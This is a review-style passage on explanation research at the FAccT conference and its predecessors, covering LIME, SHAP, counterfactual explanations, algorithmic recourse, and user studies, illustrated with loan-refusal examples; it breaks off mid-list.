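# Explanation and transparency research at the FAccT conference and its forerunners, FAT/ML and FAT*

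## The conference and what it means by explanation

The ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) is a yearly academic meeting on the social effects of computing, especially software that makes or shapes decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a professional society of computer scientists, but lawyers, philosophers and social scientists also publish at the conference. Some of the research there is about explanation, meaning how an organisation can give an account of an automated decision to the person it affects or to someone whose job is to check it. Researchers have developed several kinds of account that answer different questions, and one that helps an engineer may be of little use to an applicant who has been turned down.

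### From a workshop to a conference

The conference grew out of a one-day workshop called Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning, or FAT/ML, held in Montréal on 12 December 2014 as part of NIPS, a large machine learning conference. (Machine learning means having a computer derive a rule from past examples instead of having a programmer write it.) Earlier that year, a White House report had warned of an "opaque decision-making environment", and the organisers, Hardt and Barocas (2014), presented the workshop as a response in *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*. They asked the field how to design "expressive yet easily interpretable classifiers". A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay. They also asked whether a classifier would stay accurate once the public could see which signals it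 relied on. This worry has persisted in explanation research because people who know which signals a program uses can try to change them.

The data scientist and blogger mathbabe (2014), in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models*, recalled two different proposals from the day. Foster Provost described an algorithm that explains the outputs of another algorithm too complicated to follow. If a program had predicted from a person's Facebook "likes" that the person was gay, Provost's method ranked the likes by how much each had contributed to the prediction. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would let an outsider verify that an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone. Such records can prove that a bank applied the same rule to two applicants, but they don't include the reasons for its decisions, and mathbabe noted that the rule may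 still be unfair. The closing panel debated whether credit scoring models should be open source, and who would benefit if they were.

Under FAT/ML's later *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, organisations must be able to explain algorithmic decisions, and the data behind them, to end-users and other stakeholders in non-technical terms. The principles do not specify what the explanation has to contain.

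The first full conference followed in New York on 23 and 24 February 2018, under the name FAT*. In a press release, ACM FAccT announced 17 peer-reviewed papers and said it expected more than 450 people. The programme, ACM FAccT's *Friday, February 23 Livestream*, had a session on "Interpretability and Explainability" on the first afternoon. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles had a paper in it on the right to explanation, meaning a person's legal claim to learn how or why a computer reached a decision about them. The session also included a technical paper on machine learning and one on the ethics of risk assessment, so this strand of the conference covered both law and engineering from the start.

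The conference affiliated with the ACM in 2019 and took its present name right after the 2020 meeting. The ninth meeting ran from 25 to 28 June 2026, again in Montréal (UT Austin School of Information, 2026). According to the programme chairs in ACM FAccT's *Reflections on the FAccT 2026 Review Process* (2026), it received 985 full submissions, up from 812 the year before, and accepted 325 of them, about nineteen times the number of papers on the 2018 programme.

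From 2018 to 2021, explanation was a substantial minority interest at a conference mostly about fairness. Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Four Years of FAccT*, sorted the 224 papers and abstracts from those years by topic, allowing each to fall under several. Fairness came up in 69 per cent of them and transparency in 26 per cent, and explainability was the most common subject within transparency. No comparable figure exists for 2026 because the chairs sorted papers into six broad focus areas, and explanation is not one of them. ACM FAccT's call for papers for 2027 still lists interpretability and explainability among 36 topics of interest.

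Laufer and colleagues also mapped which papers cite which. The most-cited work in the explainability cluster was a 2016 data-mining conference paper by Ribeiro and colleagues. Several other ideas that people associate with FAccT also came from elsewhere, and lawyers and philosophers took them up at the conference.

### A refused loan

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to a person who earns £30,000 a year, but would have lent the money if the income had been £45,000. Researchers at the conference soon took up this law journal article, and its example is simple enough to illustrate most of the vocabulary.

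The bank decides using a model, a procedure derived from the records of earlier borrowers that uses facts about an applicant to predict whether they will repay. Each of these facts, such as income or the number of late payments, is called a feature. The applicant is called the decision subject, meaning the person the decision is about.

Whether anyone at the bank can explain the refusal depends on the type of model. According to *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016), the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression and named interpretability as a reason. In a logistic regression, each feature has a fixed weight and the score follows from the weighted sum, so an employee could redo the sum with a calculator and see what lowered the score. Another bank might use a gradient-boosted ensemble, which adds up the outputs of several hundred decision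 trees. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Nobody can follow the whole calculation, even though the bank has every step on file.

A model of this kind is a black box, meaning that people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The cause can be complexity or secrecy. An applicant cannot follow even a ten-line formula if the bank treats it as a trade secret. The distinction matters because publishing a model removes the secrecy but does not make several hundred decision trees easier to follow.

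The bank may still have to give reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of India, where the central bank's Fair Practices Code requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reason or reasons in writing. A bank using logistic regression could cite a weight, but the ensemble has no such weight to cite. The bank could instead name the feature that mattered most in a simplified model of that one decision, name the change that would have reversed the decision, or have a loan officer write a reason afterwards. The applicant would have no way of telling which kind of reason the bank had given.

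The weight in the logistic regression is part of the model itself, while the other answers come from outside it. Lipton made this distinction in a 2016 workshop paper, before the conference existed, and *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) brought it to the FAT* meeting of January 2019. Transparency, in this sense, concerns how a model works inside, while a post-hoc explanation concerns how the model behaved. Someone produces the explanation afterwards, by a separate method, and the model stays as complicated as it was. A loan officer, for example, can give reasons for a refusal although no one can read them off the officer's brain. Lipton points out that people who call human decisions interpretable can only mean it in this post-hoc way.

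Lipton distinguishes three meanings of transparency. The first is that a person can work through the model's entire calculation in a reasonable time. The second is that each part of the model has a plain meaning, as when one branch of a tree reads "more than two late payments". The third is that the training procedure is understood well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. An inherently interpretable model is one that people can follow directly because its builders kept it simple enough.

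The type of model doesn't guarantee this. A linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, can be harder to follow than a small neural network. The weights in a linear model can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight that a model of flu risk gives to vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or weak immunity. Similarly, a weight that a bank quotes to an applicant is real, but it would have been different, perhaps even in sign, if the bank had collected other facts.

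Explanations also differ in how much they cover. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) gives the usual definitions. A global explanation describes the overall logic of a model and should hold for any case, while a local explanation gives the reasons for one decision. The two can point to different features without either being wrong. Late payments may weigh most across all the bank's applicants, even though income decided the outcome for an applicant who has never missed a payment. The applicant with the refusal letter mainly wants the local explanation. Somebody who suspects that the bank disadvantages women needs to know the pattern across its decisions, which no single refusal can establish.

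Most post-hoc explanations of single decisions in this literature are either feature attributions or counterfactual explanations. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for its share in one output. The applicant might learn, for example, that income accounts for most of the low score. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, as in the sentence about £45,000.

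### Who asks, and what for

The people who use explanations most are those who build the models. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about fifty people from some thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, a study for the 2020 FAT* meeting. Around twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools. They mostly wanted help finding faults: why a model did badly on certain inputs, whether current applicants still resembled those in the training data, and which features they could drop. One wondered whether five features might work as well as sixty. The other thirty or so described explanations already in use. Feature attribution was by far the most popular technique, and engineers were the most common audience.

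The study lists eight of these deployments in detail. The explanations went to engineers in five, and to loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. None went to the people the decisions affected. The only deployment that used counterfactual explanations, a model about access to Medicare, was among the five for engineers.

The organisations had several reasons. Explanations often clashed with what experts in the field believed, partly because models rely on correlations with no causal basis, and companies wanted to find such problems before their customers did. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited. Others might have let an outsider reconstruct private data from the model. It was also often unclear why anyone wanted an explanation, and at some organisations explanations had become a box-ticking exercise to satisfy executives.

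Fifty interviews, many of them with members of a single industry and civil-society partnership, are not enough to estimate what share of all explanations stays in-house. There is little newer evidence. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study with engineers of news recommendation systems, still describes debugging as the main use of explanations, but cites Bhatt and colleagues for this. It also cites Kaur and colleagues, who found that data scientists often trust explanation tools too much and misuse them, so even the best-served audience may not be served well.

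Decision subjects want something else from an explanation. Wachter and colleagues name three separate aims: to understand why the decision was made, to contest it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. To contest a bank's refusal, an applicant needs a claim that could turn out to be false. If the bank has put somebody else's late payment on the applicant's file, the applicant can dispute "late payments counted against you, and we have two on record" but not "your profile did not meet our criteria". Lipton makes the same demand for falsifiable claims in general terms, and doubts whether anyone has shown how to tell a correct explanation from one that merely appeases.

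An applicant who wants to change the result needs to know what they can do differently. The literature uses the term "recourse" for a decision subject's ability to change an unfavourable decision through actions open to them. Suppose the bank truthfully told an applicant that they would have got the loan if they were ten years younger. That explanation would strongly support a complaint, but it wouldn't help the applicant meet the bank's criteria because they can't change their age.

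Regulators and auditors want to know whether a model is lawful and sound. Measuring its accuracy is not enough, because a model can predict repayment well and still discriminate. The financial firms in the study by Bhatt and colleagues audit every model internally before use, and the auditors use explanations to check whether the model's reasoning holds up in particular cases. They also change an input slightly and watch the output, since a large jump suggests that the model is unstable. Regulators may also require a lender to explain its decisions to its customers, though it is disputed whether the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does so.

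*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) distinguishes operators from developers, validators and subjects. A loan officer who decides whether to follow a model's score for an applicant is an operator. Bhatt and colleagues define the "end user" as anyone who consumes a model's output or makes a decision based on it, which describes the loan officer better than the applicant. A company can therefore keep a promise to give its end users explanations without explaining anything to the applicant.

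The lender's interests conflict with the applicant's. Lipton describes how borrowers raise their scores by asking for higher credit limits while spending as before, which improves their debt ratio but not their ability to repay. The same problem came up at the 2014 workshop. The more precisely an explanation describes how to get a better score, the better the lender's excuse for withholding it. That excuse is weaker for features such as income, because an applicant who really does raise their income to £45,000 has not tricked the lender.

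Recent work concludes that no kind of explanation is good in itself. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for a common framework for explanation methods, argues that neither a transparent model nor a plausible post-hoc account automatically meets the needs of the person who receives it. *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, a paper by Rune Nyrup and colleagues at the 2026 conference, treats explanation as an activity with a goal and a setting, according to the abstract in Aarhus University's *New article by Rune Nyrup*. That seems right, but the goals in the loan case are still definite enough to check a method against. The following sections assess whether each kind of explanation helps an engineer find a fault, an applicant understand, contest or change a refusal, or a regulator establish that the bank kept to the law.

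## Simplified models offered as explanations

When a bank refuses an applicant using a model that is too complicated to follow, an engineer can build a much simpler model that gives nearly the same outputs for similar applicants and use it to explain the refusal. LIME and SHAP both work this way, and both came from outside the conference. Several later papers at FAT* and FAccT examined how useful these explanations are to the people who receive them.

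### How LIME and SHAP work

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, works on any model because it needs only the outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps. To explain the output for one input, the program makes several thousand altered copies of that input by switching off features at random. In a text this means deleting words, and in an image it means greying out patches. The program runs every copy through the model and records the output. It then gives each copy a weight that shrinks with distance from the original, and fits a linear model (a plain weighted sum of the features) to the recorded outputs. The fit minimises

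$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\big(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\big)$$

where x is the original input, z an altered copy, z′ the record of which features are on in that copy, f the model and g the linear approximation. D measures distance, and σ sets how quickly distant copies stop counting. A cap on the number of features keeps the result short, so the user sees perhaps six features with a weight for each.

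Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and correctly classified 94 per cent of posts it had not been trained on. LIME showed that the program was relying on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. This was a reason to distrust the 94 per cent figure. LIME fails when the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, because no linear model will match it there, so they suggest giving users an estimate of the fit.

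SHAP borrows a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) the features are the players and the model's output is the winnings. The calculation is easiest to follow with a single reference input, for example a typical applicant. One starts from the reference, swaps in the real applicant's values one feature at a time, and notes how far the output moves at each swap. The size of a move can depend on which features went before, so SHAP averages over every possible order:

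$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

F is the set of all features, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before feature i. The numbers always add up to the gap between the applicant's output and the reference output. Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only way of dividing the gap that has this property, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's number when its contribution grows. Exact values require the output for every subset of features, and twenty features have over a million subsets, so in practice programs estimate the values from a sample.

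### One refusal, two reasons

Suppose a bank scores each applicant as income minus debt, in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores 20 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 20 scores 10, so the bank refuses the loan.

Take as the reference an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 20, who scores 30. Swapping in the real income lowers the score by 20. Swapping in the real debt changes nothing, because both people owe the same. SHAP therefore puts the whole shortfall of 20 on income. Now take a reference applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 5, who scores 25. This time the incomes match, and SHAP puts the whole shortfall of 15 on debt. The model has not changed, and neither has the applicant. For a linear model the general rule is

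$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

with w the feature's weight, x the applicant's value and r the reference value, so a feature on which the two people agree always gets zero.

The order of swapping made no difference here, but it does when features interact. Suppose SHAP explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score, and the reference applicant earns 50 and owes 5. Either swap alone leaves the score at 20 or above, so the decision changes only on the second swap, whichever feature that is. Averaging over both orders therefore attributes half of the change to income and half to debt.

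The applicant was 10 short of the loan threshold. Neither −20 nor −15 is that distance, because SHAP measures the distance to the reference applicant and does not use the threshold.

Lundberg and Lee's own definition starts from the model's average output over a set of data, which is less arbitrary than starting from one hand-picked person. Someone still has to choose which people to include, and the average over all applicants differs from the average over those who got a loan. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they fill in missing features. They describe using a fixed reference as highly sensitive to which reference is chosen, and none of the eight versions scored best on every technical measure.

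LIME has the same difficulty. Deleting a word switches it off, but an applicant's salary can only be changed to another salary. Mittelstadt and colleagues ask, "the contribution compared to what?" In their image example, if grey stands for "off", grey pixels will seem to have no effect on the output, and if a blurred copy stands for "off", the model will seem to ignore colour.

Both answers in the loan example are true. The lender can reasonably tell the applicant, "Compared with someone who owes what you owe and earns 50, you fell short on income," but it is misleading to leave out the comparison and call income the main reason.

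### When an approximation misleads

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt and colleagues objected more generally that most research on explainable AI fits a simple model to a complicated one and calls the result an explanation, when it is more like a scientific model. Newtonian physics works for most everyday engineering, but GPS would be too inaccurate without corrections from general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's equations safely because they know roughly where these stop working. An applicant who gets a list of weights does not know how far from their own case the weights still hold. In that situation, the paper argues, an approximation is incomprehensible at best and misleading at worst.

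Simplicity, accuracy and breadth of domain trade off against one another, so improving an approximation in one respect tends to make it worse in another. The paper illustrates the problem with an example from the researcher Tim Miller. Someone believes a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If they hear that it has three wings, they will assume it is a bee that lost one. If they hear that it has two, they may well decide it is a fly. No single number can measure how much wings matter, because losing one wing leaves the person's belief unchanged, while losing a second may well change it. They will believe the creature is a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings, so there is no sensible way to divide that belief into separate contributions from legs and wings.

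A linear model gives each feature one weight and has no weights for combinations of features. If it covers only tiny changes, it can stay accurate, but it predicts very little. If it covers a wider range of cases, such as both flies and spiders, it gets some of them wrong. Its builders can add rules for combinations, but the model then becomes about as hard to follow as the original. The same problem would arise with a bank that overlooks one late payment but rejects applicants with two.

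Mittelstadt and colleagues turned instead to research on how people explain things to each other, mostly through Miller's review of philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. People ask contrastive questions, such as why the bank refused when they had expected it to approve. They also want only one or two causes out of a great many, and the right ones depend on what they already know and care about. Explaining is also social, a conversation in which the explainer adjusts to the listener. A list of the largest weights is selective in a sense, but the size of a weight has no particular connection with what the applicant wanted to know.

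SHAP does better on the first point than the paper acknowledges, because every SHAP value is a contrast with a reference. But the applicant has no say in choosing that reference and may not know there was one.

The paper also reports doubts about the contrastive theory. The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben questions whether causal explanations are always contrastive, and thinks traditional theories could account for them even if they were. Mittelstadt and colleagues leave that dispute open and rely on Miller's evidence about what people prefer. They also cite the practical advantage that a program can search directly for a counterfactual explanation and check it exactly against the model, without using an approximation. The explanation may still be irrelevant to the person who asked for it.

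Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, takes the opposite view. Páez argues that approximations are the best way to understand a model as a whole, and that post-hoc explanation is impossible without them. Many machine learning models could never meet a demand for strictly true explanations, so Páez would drop it and consider how well a method suits the people trying to understand the model.

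The two positions partly agree. Mittelstadt and colleagues concede that approximations can be extremely useful to experts who know where the approximations fail, and to technicians whose remit has been tested. An approximation can answer any number of "what if" questions within its domain, which makes it more useful than an explanation of one decision. The doubts Mittelstadt and colleagues raise concern lay people. An applicant can't tell where the domain ends, and Páez's general case for approximations does not solve that practical problem.

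Mittelstadt and colleagues also warn that an explainer who wants to be trusted can choose an explanation that discourages a challenge, for instance by attributing a decision to an acceptable feature, such as a postcode, that stands in for a legally protected one. In the loan example, a bank that would rather discuss debt than income only needs to pick a reference applicant with the same income as the real applicant, and every number it reports will still be correct.

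As a remedy, they propose interactive explanations that help people contest decisions. Affected people should be able to question an explanation and argue about whether the decision was justified. Organisations should disclose what domain an approximation covers and why they chose it. Researchers should work out which records a system must keep so that people can later find wrong input data or classification errors. The paper does not test these proposals.

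### Explanations in use

Company practice around 2019 fits the concession about experts. Bhatt and colleagues found in interviews that feature attributions went mostly to engineers, who sometimes put them to good use. For example, one organisation analysing video of drivers' faces discovered that its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people who smile also raise their cheeks.

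Another organisation explained credit models for lenders, whose risk analysts reviewed SHAP values before a model went live to check whether it used the features a human would use. This check catches some faults, but it would also reject an accurate explanation of a model that works in an unusual way. The organisation could also produce sentences for customers, saying, for example, that age decided 55 per cent of the outcome. Applicants were not yet receiving these sentences, which may be for the best because they do not identify the applicant used for comparison.

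Experiments at the conference have also tested whether explanations improve the decisions of people who work with a model. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), online workers guessed from eight features whether people in 1994 census data earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. They then saw the model's guess and chose between the two. On their own, the workers were right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for the model.

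In the first experiment, with 72 people, some participants also saw how confident the model was. They followed it more often when its confidence was high, as they should, but their final accuracy did not improve. The second experiment replaced the confidence score with a SHAP chart. People followed the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or close to chance, and accuracy again did not improve. Only nine people saw the charts, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants checked whether the top feature looked sensible. Marital status often ranked first and always looked sensible, even when the bars for and against the prediction almost cancelled out.

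They also reread a study from the 2019 meeting in which Lai and Tan found that explanations improved people's decisions in a task about spotting deception. The model was right 87 per cent of the time and people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, so anything that made people accept the model's answers more often would have helped. With explanations, people also accepted more of its wrong answers.

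In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on a real task with three professional fraud analysts, who reviewed payments to an online retailer that the retailer's model could not classify with confidence. The analysts first saw the payment data alone, then the data with the model's score, then both with an explanation from one of three attribution methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter). In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) reran the experiment with the same analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15 per cent, which the first study had raised to 50, and let analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague. They also added two kinds of placebo explanation, one made of random features and the other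 of irrelevant features such as the last two digits of an IP address.

| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, Jesus and colleagues | Seconds per case | Revenue lost to errors, Amarasinghe and colleagues | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 62.0% | 60 | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and model score | 51.0% | 45 | 8.9% | 51 |
| … with LIME | 58.6% | 50 | 11.6% | 58 |
| … with SHAP | 59.7% | 46 | 9.7% | 67 |
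| … with TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43 | 10.0% | 66 |
| … with random features | – | – | 9.0% | 56 |
| … with irrelevant features | – | – | 9.7% | 62 |

In the first study, the model's score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy, but the improvement was not statistically significant. In the rerun, accuracy rose from 77 to 82 per cent with the score, so there was no lost accuracy to recover. Accuracy is a poor measure at a 15 per cent fraud rate, since an analyst who approved everything would be right 85 per cent of the time, so Amarasinghe and colleagues also counted the money lost to wrong decisions. Explanations did not reduce that amount. They slowed the analysts down and did no better than the placebos.

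The analysts nevertheless felt certain of more of their decisions when they had a genuine explanation, between 27 and 36 per cent compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. Only three people took part, and they went through the conditions in a fixed order, so the results are weak evidence for any general claim, and practice may account for some of the differences in speed.

Newer studies have mostly produced similar results. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues had 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, make 3,735 case reviews with either one of the eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. None of the versions improved performance, but explanations consistently raised confidence. Staff at the company Feedzai worked on this study and both earlier fraud experiments, so the three are not independent. However, Feedzai's fraud-review systems could show such explanations, so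 the company has little to gain from finding them useless. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right 49.8 per cent of the time after seeing an AI's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing its explanation, but their confidence rose.

Having language models turn SHAP values into fluent prose does not obviously help. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) examines such explanations and concludes that they prompt trust more than they aid decisions. It cites work from 2025 in which users found empty explanations as satisfying as ones they could act on.

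However, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and cites studies in which explanations made people rely less on wrong answers. The largest source of contrary evidence is *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an automated review of 420 papers on people working with generative AI. The gain from working with the AI rather than alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. The review also left out experiments with simple predictive models, so the result has little bearing on a bank's use of LIME or SHAP.

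Mittelstadt and colleagues' concession that approximations serve experts requires those experts to know where an approximation stops being reliable. The analysts in the fraud studies were experts in fraud, but nobody had taught them this about SHAP values, so the studies don't count against the concession. The engineers who caught the cheek detector were testing the model itself, and an explanation that exposes a fault is useful for that even if it never improves a decision. There is much weaker support for giving reviewers explanations to improve their decisions, and the rise in confidence is a reason against it. None of these experiments tested whether an explanation helped a refused applicant contest the refusal, so they did not test the paper's main claim.

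Researchers at the conference still call for interaction. In *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, Nyrup, Connelly and colleagues (2026) argue that explanation should be interaction rather than a transfer of information, and they work through cases in feature attribution, interface design and school lessons about AI. They say a faithful attribution can still be a poor explanation if it doesn't fit the goals and tools of the people using it. The fraud analysts said something similar when Amarasinghe and colleagues interviewed them afterwards. They wanted to know how the highlighted features matched their own past decisions, and they wanted the screen rearranged around those features so they didn't have to scan the whole transaction.

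## Counterfactual explanations and advice on changing a decision

A counterfactual explanation, such as the sentence about £45,000, is exactly true of the model, unlike a list of weights from LIME. Wachter and colleagues had proposed the method in a law journal, and computer scientists at FAT* and FAccT took it up mostly to help applicants get a better result next time. They found that an accurate statement about a model can still be bad advice.

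### Searching for the nearest change

To train a model, a program adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. To find a counterfactual, it keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input:

$$\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here x is the person's actual data, x′ the altered data, f the model and y′ the output the person wants. The first term is zero when the altered data produce that output. The second term, d, measures how much the data have changed. The program finds the best x′ for a given λ, raises λ to increase the penalty for missing y′, and repeats until the output is close enough to y′.

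The result depends heavily on how one measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest

$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To compute it, one takes the median of the feature across the data, notes how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those distances. A change of five points then counts for little in a feature where people often differ by ten, and for a lot where they differ by half a point. Adding up absolute changes, instead of squared ones, also tends to leave most features untouched, which keeps the explanation short.

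One test used records of law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from a student's race, earlier grade average and score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. Models trained on these records are known to be biased against black students. For each of five students, the program searched for the smallest change in the inputs that would make the predicted grade exactly average.

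With plain squared distance, the search returned fractions and negative numbers for race, which the data code as 0 for white and 1 for black. Wachter and colleagues therefore ran the search twice per student, with race fixed at each value, and kept the nearer result. The results then included impossible grade averages. A student with an average of 3.7 would have needed −1.6, and one with 2.7 would have needed 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. Squared distance treats a grade point and an LSAT point as equally large. For the student with 3.7, the proposed change of 5.3 grade points and 2.1 LSAT points gives a squared distance of about 32, whereas lowering only the LSAT score, from 48 to 32.4, gives about 243.

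The weighted distance gave sensible numbers. These are three of the five results:

| Student | Grade average | LSAT | Predicted grade (0 = average) | Change that makes it average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, white | 3.1 | 39.0 | 0.17 | LSAT of 34.0 |
| Person 3, black | 3.3 | 28.0 | −0.77 | LSAT of 33.5, "and you were 'white'" |
| Person 5, white | 2.7 | 18.3 | −0.57 | LSAT of 34.9 |

Person 3's result is evidence that the network uses race. The program reports only the nearest change, so race may also have affected Person 1's prediction even though it doesn't appear in that result. For Person 1, losing five exam points was nearer than a change of race, so the explanation doesn't show what a change of race would have done. Wachter and colleagues make this point, and they expect large-scale statistics to be better than individual explanations at uncovering bias.

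### More than one answer

One remedy is to report several changes. Chris Russell, who co-wrote the law journal article, developed a way to do this for linear models in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019). The program finds the nearest counterfactual, forbids the change it has just used, and searches again.

Russell reran the five law students with a logistic regression. Person 1 now got three answers: the prediction would have fallen below average if the student had scored 33.9 on the LSAT, had a grade average of 2.5, or been black. This was a different model, so the result doesn't prove that the original network treated Person 1 the same way, but it shows that a single answer can miss the effect of race. Only 6 per cent of the students in the data were black, which made a change of race count as a very large change. Russell notes that with a slightly less biased model,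 the original method might never have revealed the bias.

The weighted distance also fails for yes-or-no features. At least half of the people share the more common value, so the feature's median absolute deviation is zero and the formula divides by zero. Russell used a scaled standard deviation for such features.

On credit data from FICO, some counterfactual explanations were useful for contesting a decision. One applicant would have got a good score if an external risk estimate had been 72 instead of a code for a missing record, so the applicant learns exactly what to correct. Explanations later in a list can be absurd. One requires thirteen changes, including that the applicant's oldest account had been open for 803 months (67 years) instead of 88 months. Russell says these later explanations are not suitable for applicants.

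Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, search for the whole set at once, and their method also works for neural networks. The program minimises the distance of each counterfactual from the original input, as before, but subtracts a reward for variety. The reward is the determinant of a table K with entries

$$K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}$$

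where c_i and c_j are two of the counterfactuals. If there are only two, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1+d)², which is zero when they are identical and approaches one as they move apart. Users can also set limits, such as a maximum income, or say which features may change. On four datasets the sets were much more varied than those from earlier methods. Mothilal and colleagues measured this with formulas, which they acknowledge cannot replace experiments with people.

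### Restricting advice to possible actions

A varied list may still contain nothing the applicant can do. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, first presented at FAT/ML and then at FAT* 2019, therefore search over actions:

$$\min_{a}\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\;\;a\in A(x)$$

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with data x. These actions cannot change age, can change "has a PhD" from no to yes but not back, and must keep the number of credit cards a whole number. For a linear model, standard optimisation software takes less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action that would change the decision or prove that there is none.

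The proof that an applicant has no recourse is the more original part. If an ordinary search returns "you would have got the loan if you were younger", it may have missed another way for the applicant to get the loan. Ustun and colleagues' method can rule that out, so a lender could check a sample of applicants before using a model and count how many would have no recourse. Even a simple, fully public model can leave people without recourse if it uses age or sets a strict threshold. But the proof depends on the limits someone has set on how much each feature can change. With a loose limit on income, a model passes even if an applicant would have to go from earning $50,000 a year to $1 million.

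Ustun and colleagues suggest that the notices American lenders already send to rejected applicants also list changes that would get them approved. In their made-up example, the applicant could go from five credit cards to three or cut a debt from $3,250 to $1,000.

### The reasons American lenders must give

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, in practice no more than four. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, a FAT* 2020 paper, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) compared these notices with counterfactual explanations. Both name only a few features, but they choose them differently. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just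 passed, or among all applicants, and naming the factors with the largest shortfalls. For a model that adds up points, this is the same calculation as SHAP with an average applicant as the reference.

A notice that ranks reasons by how far an applicant falls behind people who only just passed can differ from a counterfactual, even in a simple case. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) imagines a bank that lends if income plus five times savings comes to at least $225,000. An applicant with an income of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 reaches $200,000. If the people who only just passed had an average income of $90,000 and average savings of $27,000, the applicant would be $15,000 behind them on income and $2,000 behind on savings, which counts as $10,000 in the bank's formula. The notice would therefore name income first, but the nearest counterfactual in the paper is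 $5,000 more in savings.

Barocas and colleagues argue that principal reasons and counterfactuals serve different purposes. A principal reason justifies the decision by telling applicants what counted most against them, which they deserve to know even if they can't change it. A counterfactual gives practical guidance. If a decision was based mainly on race, a counterfactual about something easier to change could persuade the applicant that they had control over the outcome. This would be a poor way to comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which is an anti-discrimination law. But notices that give principal reasons are hard to act on. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short, and need not say how much longer would have been enough.

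### What the advice takes for granted

According to Barocas and colleagues, explanations of both kinds rest on four assumptions that people rarely examine:

- A change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do.
- The training data alone show how a change in one feature compares with a change in another.
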